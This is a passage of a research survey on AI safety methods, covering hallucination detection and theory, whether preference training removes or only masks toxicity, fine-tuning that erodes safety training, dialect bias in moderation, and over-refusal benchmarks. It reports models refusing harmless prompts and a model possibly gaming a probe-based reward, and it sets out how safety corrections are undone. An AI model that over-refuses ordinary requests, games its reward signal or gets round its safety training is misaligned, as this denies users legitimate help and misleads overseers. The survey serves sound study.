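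An F1 score can also give the wrong idea of what users will experience. A score of 0.84 could mean that precision and recall are both 84%, or that the guard catches every violation but 28% of its blocks are mistaken. Precision also depends on how common violations are. If half of the texts in a test break the policy, a guard with 84% precision and recall wrongly blocks 16% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 real replies with 20 abusive ones, the same guard would block 17 abusive replies and 157 harmless ones. A developer therefore needs to know how much harmless text the guard blocks in ordinary use, which F1 doesn't measure. A guard will also usually miss more abuse in use than in a test on ordinary text, because some people deliberately word things to get past filters.

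## Whether a model can tell what it does not know

Teaching a model to abstain works only if its internal states differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't. If they don't, developers have to rely on search and other outside checks. Some researchers argue that hallucination is unavoidable whichever approach a developer takes, but their proofs cover a narrower situation.

### Writing a reply and judging one

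The theorems that Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* concern models that have only been pretrained. They compare two tasks: writing a reply, and judging whether a given reply is valid. The test for the second task mixes valid replies from the training data with an equal share of false ones picked at random. Any language model can take it. A reply counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ E, where E is the number of possible false replies, and as "invalid" otherwise. The first theorem is:

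error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V ÷ E − δ

V is the number of valid replies. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to replies above the threshold and those replies' share of the training data.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 364, and no date passes it because each has a probability of 1 ÷ 365. The model therefore judges all the wrong dates correctly and the right one incorrectly. The right date makes up half of the test, so the error rate in judging is 50%. The formula then gives an error rate in writing of at least 2 × 50% − 1 ÷ 364, or 99.7%, if δ is zero. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

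The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test, in which each false reply has a share of only 1/(2E). The model writes any false reply above the threshold with a probability greater than 1/E, which is more than twice that share. Valid replies below the threshold also lead to errors, because a calibrated model has to put as much total probability below the threshold as the training data does. The few valid replies there can't account for all of it, so the rest goes to false ones.

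### Facts that appear only once

Another of the theorems applies this to facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. It uses the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate in writing ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

In a set of ten training examples about birthdays, five might give Einstein's, three Marie Curie's, and two might each give the birthday of a different person who appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is then 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. Alan Turing worked out that this rate estimates the share of future examples that will be about people the model has never seen. The model can only guess these people's birthdays, and nearly every guess is wrong, so its error rate is about 20%.

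The formula needs far more than ten examples. With a billion examples, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each, so a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 19%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate would be no higher than about 20%, so the minimum could not be much higher. That model remembers every birthday it has seen, even once. All its errors concern people missing from the data, and the one-off facts are only a way to estimate how many such people there are.

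*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes from an earlier version of the theorem that a developer could use simple counts in the training data to estimate how often a well-calibrated model hallucinates.

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that users ask about the same mix of subjects as the data cover, and that δ is small. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Post-training doesn't have to keep δ small. For example, a model that answers every birthday question with "I don't know" makes no errors. If the training data always gave a date, its δ is 1, and the formula's minimum falls below zero. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, said in a talk in December 2025 that post-training could in principle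 reduce hallucination to zero.

The theorem also has little bearing on facts that appear often. Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, as it predicts. But they still invent references, even though other texts usually mention a published paper many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Testing the prediction

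*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the predicted link between one-off facts and hallucination on models small enough to train thousands of times. Each model chose the next item in a film record (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) based only on the item before it. As the share of one-off facts in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' records that were false rose from about 0% to 50%. The share of false records can be lower than the share of one-off facts because the models also became less calibrated.

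Miao and Kearns then deliberately made language models miscalibrated. They fine-tuned T5-Small on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in training. The model's hallucination rate in free writing fell by roughly 40%. However, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating them early reduced it by 8% to 10%.

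The method also has limited value for someone with a specific question. Part of the improvement comes from the model writing more often about the biographies it knows best. T5-Small's accuracy on direct questions about a named person stopped improving after the repetition, whereas it kept rising slowly under ordinary training.

### The proof that every model must fail

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a more sweeping argument, which needs no assumption about calibration or training data. It adapts a proof that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in one column and all the questions in a row, then define the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on:

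| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | yes | yes |

Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong, however long the list is. A stronger version of the argument chooses a correct answer to question 1 that differs from the first model's answer, a correct answer to question 2 that differs from the first two models' answers, and so on. This requires questions with more than two possible answers. Each model is then wrong on infinitely many questions.

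The proof is valid, but it depends on defining the correct answers so that they contradict the models. It also allows only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is that output. If abstaining were always acceptable, a model that always abstained would never hallucinate, and the proof would fail.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, which holds even if the model has to answer. A model can fail on infinitely many questions that together make up a tiny share of what people ask. For example, if it failed on every question longer than a million words, hardly any user would notice. The paper proves that developers can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as they like, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long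 the inputs will be.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument of Xu and colleagues and concludes that hallucination is pervasive. That conclusion needs further evidence, because the number of questions a model fails on doesn't show how often users will ask one. The theorem about one-off facts is more relevant in practice, because it gives a rate and there often isn't enough good data on such facts.

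Neither argument rules out a model that abstains whenever it would be wrong. OpenAI adds that a model can need less ability to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate how confident to be. Whether real models can do this has to be tested experimentally.

### Asking the same question ten times

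If a model gives different answers to the same question, that is one sign that it does not know the answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls wrong answers that vary in this way confabulations. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

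Comparing the wording of the answers isn't enough, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy measures disagreement about meaning instead:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Work out the share of answers in each group and combine the shares:

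semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of share × ln share)

The table uses invented answers to a question about the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, who was Dulce of Barcelona.

| Ten answers | Shares | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All name Dulce, each in different words | 1 | 0 |
| Five name Dulce, three Urraca and two Matilda | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 |
| All name Urraca, each in different words | 1 | 0 |

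The calculation for the second row is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03. Counting every wording as a separate answer would give the first row a score of ln 10, or 2.3, and wrongly suggest that the model was unsure. The third row shows the method's main weakness, which is that it cannot distinguish a consistent error from knowledge.

The full version of the method weights each answer by its token probabilities. Counting the answers, as here, works about as well and needs only the model's text, so customers of a closed model can use it too.

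Farquhar and colleagues tested it on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
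| Entropy of the exact wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

A score of 0.79 means the method still ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order. Some of these mistakes come from how the method groups answers. For example, when one answer dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the method treated them as different and flagged a correct answer.

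The models in this test are now old, and the ranking may have changed. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked better in larger models, so this method could come to match semantic entropy. It also takes less compute, because semantic entropy requires ten extra answers and many comparisons between them.

### How models recognise familiar names

Repeated sampling shows that a model is unsure but not why. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the cause inside Gemma 2, using sparse autoencoders. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Each feature then received a score:

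separation = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that do

Some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four subjects. One of the features for unknown names responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

These features also affect whether the model refuses to answer. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the 2-billion-parameter version refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening this feature could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

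The features found in the pretrained model also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have used a signal that already existed. This supports the case for training models to abstain, because such training may only need to connect an existing signal to a behaviour.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names suppress it. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it has no record of Michael Batkin, an unknown name, when asked about him. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

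The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the model lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the familiar-name features, which weakened the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

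This suggests that the model partly relies on whether it recognizes the subject, which is a poor guide to whether it knows a particular fact about it. Afonso II would be a risky case because his name appears in many texts that don't mention his mother. But Anthropic's researchers say they have found only part of the mechanism. They had to change the features far beyond their usual levels to get clear effects, and activating the unknown-name features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

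### Catching invented names during writing

A probe can look for signs of invention at every token, without any extra answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long replies. They collected replies to thousands of prompts about science, famous people, research papers and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and labelled it as supported or not. The probe reads the activations h of each token at a layer near the end of the model:

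probability that the token is part of an invention = σ( w · h + b )

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. A phrase's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in just one of them. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the final digits may be wrong.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Training a small set of added weights in the model along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, a follow-up paper, argues that a probe like this one, which computes a simple weighted sum, misses more complex patterns, and replaces it with a small neural network.

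The labels are imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, Claude found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged names and dates. Names were also labeled as invented if Claude found too little evidence for them. A probe trained on such labels may partly learn to flag obscure details, whether or not they are true.

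The probes also worked on text that a different model had written, so developers can reuse one expensive set of labels. But this makes it less clear that a probe detects the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, since the probed model did not write it. The probe may instead detect that a statement looks wrong or unfamiliar, which is closer to the judging task in the theorem of Kalai and colleagues.

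Obeso and colleagues tested a system that stopped and abstained when the probe's score rose too high, which made its answers more reliable. Recognising a false name late does less harm here than when a program steers word choice, because the system only has to stop and doesn't need to find the right name.

### Using a probe as the reward

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, goes further by using probes to train the model. The probes first pick out claims in a reply that may be hallucinated. The model then learns, through reinforcement learning, to correct claims it is uncertain about, with rewards based on signals from its own activations. The same signals can guide extra computation when the model is in use.

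A probe is attractive because it needs little extra computation. It scores every claim in a long answer using numbers the model has already computed, whereas a search-based checker has to look up each claim.

Using a probe's scores as the reward carries two risks. Errors that the probe can't detect receive full reward, so training does nothing to remove them. The model might also learn to produce activations that score well on the probe without making its claims more accurate. A developer who uses this method should therefore check the results against outside sources, because the probe's scores could improve even if accuracy doesn't.

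### Errors that a model makes with confidence

Farquhar and colleagues say the consistent errors that semantic entropy misses can come from a common misconception in the training data or a systematic fault in reasoning. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* describes a similar problem in which a model can give invalid explanations with high confidence.

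Farquhar and colleagues believe that inconsistent errors are a large part of the problem, because semantic entropy catches only those errors and still did better than their trained classifier, which could in principle catch consistent errors too.

The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA gives a rough estimate of how often stronger models repeat their errors. A model's share of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its net score. Without a stated scoring rule, the check reduced wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, so about a third of these models' errors were the same both times. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell only from 30% to 20%, so about two thirds of its errors were the same both times.

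Before the check, Claude had abstained on about a third of the questions, while the other three had abstained on 7% or fewer. Claude had probably already declined many questions on which its answers would have varied. If so, repeated sampling will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models get better at abstaining.

A probe might catch some consistent errors, because it learns from examples of false statements and not from disagreement between answers. However, probes can be less accurate on new subjects. Farquhar and colleagues' classifier did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. Obeso and colleagues had more success. Their probes trained on long replies also worked on short trivia answers and even flagged wrong answers in mathematics, but probes trained on short answers did worse on long text than those trained on long replies. Farquhar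 and colleagues used only 400 training examples from each set, which may partly explain why their classifier did less well on new subjects.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest using an uncertainty signal to decide when a system should search, which can still save money. But if the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, the signal would never trigger a search. Where mistakes are serious, the system would have to look up confident answers too.

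### What would settle the question

The disagreement comes down to whether a model's activations differ when it is confidently wrong and when it is confidently right. An experiment could test this in four steps:

1. Ask a current model thousands of factual questions, each many times, and keep only the answers that hardly ever change.
2. Pair each wrong answer with a right one about the same person or thing, so that a probe can't succeed by spotting obscure names.
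3. Train a probe on some subjects, such as history and film, and test it on others, such as medicine and law.
4. Compare it with a search-based checker at the same rate of false alarms.

The evaluation of semantic entropy left this question open because it counted consistent and inconsistent errors together. If the probe scored near 0.9 on the new subjects, the model would hold information about its errors that doesn't appear in its answers, and training it to abstain could prevent many of those errors. A score near 0.5 would be weaker evidence for relying on outside sources, because a better probe might still find a signal. The result could also differ by type of error. A model that has learned a common myth from thousands of web pages may have no internal signal that the myth is false, while one that has mixed up two medieval queens may still have the right name stored.

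## Whether toxicity is removed or only suppressed

A model that has stopped writing abuse may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability and seldom use it. An ordinary toxicity test can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters because a model that still has the ability could write abuse again if a developer retrains it for another purpose, or if people use it in a language that the correction didn't cover.

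Advocates of cleaner data, such as Maini and colleagues, say that later training only hides a model's capacity for toxic output. Advocates of later correction reply that users see only the output, so reliable suppression is enough. They add that a model has to recognise abuse in order to refuse requests for it or moderate other people's posts. Li and colleagues, who pretrained models on 4chan posts, argue that if later training can't eliminate a model's knowledge of toxicity, developers might as well strengthen that knowledge so that the model can better tell when its own output is toxic. Their models became steadily better at detecting toxic statements as the share of 4chan text rose.

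### What DPO changes inside a model

Most of the mechanistic evidence concerns DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. They first trained a probe that told toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy, then looked for neurons that push the model's activations in the probe's direction. A neuron adds this to the activations:

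neuron's contribution = f(k · x) × v

Here x is the list of activations that reaches the neuron, k and v are weights, and f turns negative numbers into values close to zero. In some neurons, v makes insults and swear words more likely. Suppose k is (2, −1) and x is (3, 1). Then k · x is 5, and the neuron adds a large multiple of v. If earlier layers change slightly and x becomes (1, 3), k · x is −1 and the neuron adds almost nothing, although k and v have not changed.

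DPO largely suppressed toxicity in GPT-2 rather than removing it. It lowered average toxicity on difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights of the toxic neurons. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up and moved the activations away from the values that trigger those neurons. To test this, Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic neurons easier to trigger, and toxicity rose back to 0.458.

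That result shows that the neurons can still produce toxic text, but *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* found that avoiding them isn't the main way DPO works. The researchers took four models from before DPO, set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO, and measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced. The last two columns give that share, first for the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity and then for every neuron whose contribution DPO had moved away from toxicity.

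| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | Share from the 256 most toxic neurons | Share from all neurons that moved away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 16% | 117% |

The neurons in the last column make up 52% to 58% of each model's total. Some promote toxic words and became less active, while others oppose toxic words and became more active. The share can exceed 100% because this test leaves out the remaining neurons, which DPO moved *towards* toxicity.

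The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, since the researchers picked those neurons by how DPO had changed them. In a second experiment, they used nothing from the DPO-trained models and shifted the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction a toxicity probe indicated. Toxicity fell at least as far as with DPO on all four models, though the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well. So the effect seems to be spread thinly across the network. The account is less simple if toxicity has several directions instead of one. When the researchers tried three in GPT-2 Medium, many neurons moved away from toxicity along one direction and towards it along another.

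The two studies propose different mechanisms, but both conclude that DPO leaves the model's capacity for toxic output in place. The later study describes this capacity as "merely thinly masked" and suggests that small disturbances anywhere in the model could bring it back. It infers this from activations, and retraining a corrected model would test whether the toxicity returns.

### Trying to erase it

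Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, and also tried to remove the capacity for toxic output. Their method, REPO, uses the same kind of pairs as DPO. A small classifier learns to tell from the activations at each token whether they come from the toxic or the harmless text. REPO trains the language model to make the classifier fail, while a penalty keeps the language model's predictions on the harmless text close to the original model's.

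The researchers then fine-tuned the corrected models on 1,000 harmless examples. The table gives average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts before and after this extra training.

| Model | No correction | DPO | REPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.513 | 0.224 → 0.237 | 0.206 → 0.207 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.486 | 0.244 → 0.304 | 0.215 → 0.216 |

Fine-tuning on harmless text undid about 4% of DPO's improvement on GPT-2 Medium and 25% on Gemma 2B, but almost none of REPO's. This was a mild test because the text came from the harmless half of the pairs used for the correction, so fine-tuning on a company's own data could undo more of the improvement.

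If REPO leaves a classifier unable to find toxicity in a model's activations, the model itself may also be worse at recognising abuse. Fluency and MMLU scores hardly changed, but neither measures that skill. In GPT-2 Medium, recognising abuse and writing it appear to overlap. Lee and colleagues trained their probe only to recognise toxic comments, yet subtracting its direction from the activations cut the toxicity of the model's own text from 0.453 to 0.245.

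### Early repair and later correction compared

Fine-tuning a model after pretraining can reduce toxicity as much as intervening during pretraining, when toxicity is measured straight after training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) applied the same detoxification method at both stages and found comparable reductions. Fine-tuning cut expected maximum toxicity to between a third and a fifth of its original level. For the models pretrained in the study, this took about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

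The case for early repair therefore depends on how durable it is. Most studies of durability measure compliance with harmful requests, which is only indirect evidence about toxicity. In these studies, the damage from later fine-tuning varies with the data. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), a harmless dataset raised the success rate of harmful requests by only 1.6 percentage points on average, while legal and cybersecurity data did more harm.

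Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Can Native Safety Travel?* They took the 1.7-billion-parameter model that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on repaired text and an ordinary model of the same size. They gave both the same safety training, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. A third model, described below, learned from the safety-pretrained one.

| Model | Harmful requests complied with, before → after mathematics | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
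|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on repaired text | 0.2% → 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary pretraining | 2.6% → 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary pretraining, taught by the first model | 0.2% → 5.2% | 48.2% |

The safety-pretrained model held up far better, but it was also much less capable, scoring 26.6% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. A model that weak may fail to give harmful help because it lacks the ability. The repaired text probably doesn't explain all of the gap in ability. Maini and colleagues found little loss when they compared their model with a baseline they had pretrained themselves, so the ordinary model here may have had other advantages.

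The third row shows that some durability can be added after pretraining. The ordinary model wrote replies and was trained to bring its probabilities for each next token closer to those of a teacher, the safety-pretrained model. When the teacher was instead an ordinary model with later safety training, the compliance rate after training on mathematics was 15.8%, so the benefit came from the teacher's pretraining. The benefit was smaller in larger models from another family. For Llama 3 8B, the method lowered the final rate only from 16.7% to 11.9%.

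### Ignorance works better for facts than for manners

The model in the first row was still trained on text about abuse, because its repaired text explained the harm instead of leaving it out. Deletion alone made models less safe in Maini and colleagues' tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a model from Maini's group that was pretrained on filtered data, and found that it resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered baseline.

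The same researchers had much more success removing hazardous biology from pretraining data. Shang and colleagues later fine-tuned one of these filtered models on school mathematics, and its accuracy on questions about the missing material rose only from 24.6% to 25.2%. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.3% for a different model of similar size, which had learned the material and then been trained to forget it. Mathematics problems contain no biology, so the second model must still have had the knowledge.

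O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for a propensity such as toxicity, which needs no special knowledge. This seems plausible, since a model can't easily reconstruct a laboratory protocol it never saw but can assemble an insult from ordinary words. If they are right, it may be impossible to remove toxicity in the strict sense, and the practical choice is between shallow and deep suppression.

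*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) fits this view. It includes regular reflections on safety in pretraining, so the model learns to judge harmful text instead of never being exposed to it. After harmless fine-tuning, the model complied with almost no harmful requests when given a prompt that triggered such a reflection. Deliberate attempts to undo a correction can do much more damage. In the same study, they raised the compliance rate to above 75% in a model pretrained with Maini and colleagues' recipe.

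### Languages the correction didn't cover

Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) conclude in *A Survey of Toxicity Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that the benefit of training often doesn't appear in every language a model knows. This suggests that training doesn't remove toxicity altogether. Methods that work in English regularly do worse in languages with little training text or complex word forms. Preference tuning can carry over from one language to another, but how well depends on the amount of text available and how similarly the model represents the two languages. It can also make the model's writing in other languages worse.

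The choice of training language can reverse the effect. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) fine-tuned Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, on one language at a time and tested each version in seven languages. On neutral prompts, training on Chinese changed the average toxicity score by 12.5 points, while training on Russian moved it 0.5 points the other way.

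Adding a language later can weaken a model's refusals. Dan and colleagues cite an experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which this happened after fine-tuning a model to learn a language with little available text, although the data contained nothing harmful.

Poor transfer to other languages doesn't prove that the toxicity was only suppressed. A model might represent abuse partly separately in each language, so erasing it in English would leave it intact in the others. Toxicity is also hard to measure across languages, because classifiers are less reliable on dialects and mixed-language text, and translating everything into English first can hide abuse or introduce it. Cleaning the pretraining data has the same problem, because a filter that misses abuse in Amharic will leave it in the training text.

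### What larger models might change

The studies that directly compared early repair with later correction used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that their results on 1.7-billion-parameter models may not extend to leading ones. The durability comparisons also measured compliance or knowledge of biology, not how much abusive text the models wrote. A proper test, which few organisations could afford, would involve pretraining two large models that differ only in how toxic text is handled in their pretraining data, correcting both in the same way, fine-tuning both on ordinary data, and then scoring their writing in several languages.

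Whether toxicity is removed or only suppressed matters more when people other than the developer can change the model. The developer of a closed model can rerun the toxicity tests after every update and correct any toxicity that has returned, so shallow suppression may be good enough. Once the weights are public, other people fine-tune the model for purposes and languages that the developer never tested, and the suppression can wear off without the developer finding out.

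## What safer and more cautious output costs

A developer who worries that suppressed toxicity will return can correct the model more strongly or put a stricter filter around it. Much of the resulting harm falls on people who never wrote anything abusive. The model handles some people's dialects badly, the filter removes some people's harmless posts, and others get no answer to an ordinary question. Developers also need more computing power and sometimes lose customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that users of a company that routes requests between AI models wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept interrupting them.

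### What detoxified models lost in 2021

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text after removing every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. This lowered the toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 87% to 41%. It fell to 8% with an added output filter, which generated up to four continuations and favoured the least toxic.

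Human judges agreed that toxicity had fallen, but the automatic score became less reliable as toxicity fell. After strong corrections, Perspective API still rated some continuations as likely toxic, but the judges found most of these harmless. For the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering that score would partly be teaching the model not to mention gay people.

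The strictest filter also left the model predicting ordinary web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The loss was uneven, because the unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Filtering also hurt prediction more for tweets in African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, than for tweets in white-aligned English.

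Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with four other corrections to GPT-2 Medium. One, which adjusted the model's activations during generation, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Another used a small guide model to steer word choice, much as DExperts does. Before correction, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. With the guide model at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

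Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and so much abuse targets minorities that the names of these groups become associated with the toxic label. A model trained on such labels learns to avoid the dialect and the names along with the insults. Better labels should reduce the harm, whichever method a developer uses.

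### Whether the bias persists

Recent tests still show this bias in the tools that developers use to clean data and screen text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 filters over equal numbers of web texts that a dialect classifier had labelled as African American or white mainstream English. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the African American English texts. The dialect labels were poor, though. When native speakers checked texts from another web collection, they found features of African American English in fewer than a third of those the classifier was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, so some filters may have been removing junk.

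Toxicity classifiers show the bias more directly. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a model from the makers of Detoxify, a classifier that several detoxification studies used. On average, toxic-bert scored African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity as standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for hatred of a group.

Commercial moderation services both flag harmless text and miss hateful text. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five of these services in 2024. On one set of short posts, every service wrongly flagged at least 41% of the harmless ones. On another set, which consists mostly of implicit hate, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half were harmless. Perspective API flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in that set but missed 75.4% of the hateful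 ones.

Moderation systems built on language models can take a written policy as input, but they still often misjudge reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared the judgments of eight such systems and Perspective API with those of annotators from the communities concerned, using 300 posts. The systems' agreement with the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was lowest for a slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard, which was designed for chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Most of these systems date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

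When Chance and Chang changed the policy of the guard model ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed slurs, its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the change lowered the harm scores the model gave to hateful posts as well as reclaimed ones, so it would also let more abuse through.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that moderation systems both block harmless speech and miss abuse because they judge a message by its wording instead of what it does. They tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful sentences and harmless look-alikes. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling them apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew.

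Going back to RLHF wouldn't remove the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research that found biases against African American Language in reward models too. The recent studies test filters and classifiers but don't repeat the 2021 experiments on newly detoxified models, so they show that the cause persists but not how much it degrades today's models.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

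Tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest matches safe prompts with unsafe ones that have a similar structure. For example, a safe prompt might ask how to kill a frozen computer program, and its unsafe match how to kill a neighbour. OR-Bench collects borderline prompts that look like unsafe instructions. Llama 3 8B refused one that asked for help with a website for debatable content and free speech.

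Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models. The table shows five of them on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts that led to unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost unrelated. Qwen did well on both and Airavata badly on both, so a model doesn't have to refuse many harmless prompts to be safe. But this comparison can't show what happens when a developer makes one model stricter, where the trade-off is easier to see. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. In Chen and colleagues' GLM experiment, the version that did best against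 harassment refused too often to be acceptable.

Refusals are also uneven. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Al Hasan and Biswas quote a prompt from someone who was proud to be Jewish, to which Llama 3 8B replied that it couldn't provide discriminatory content.

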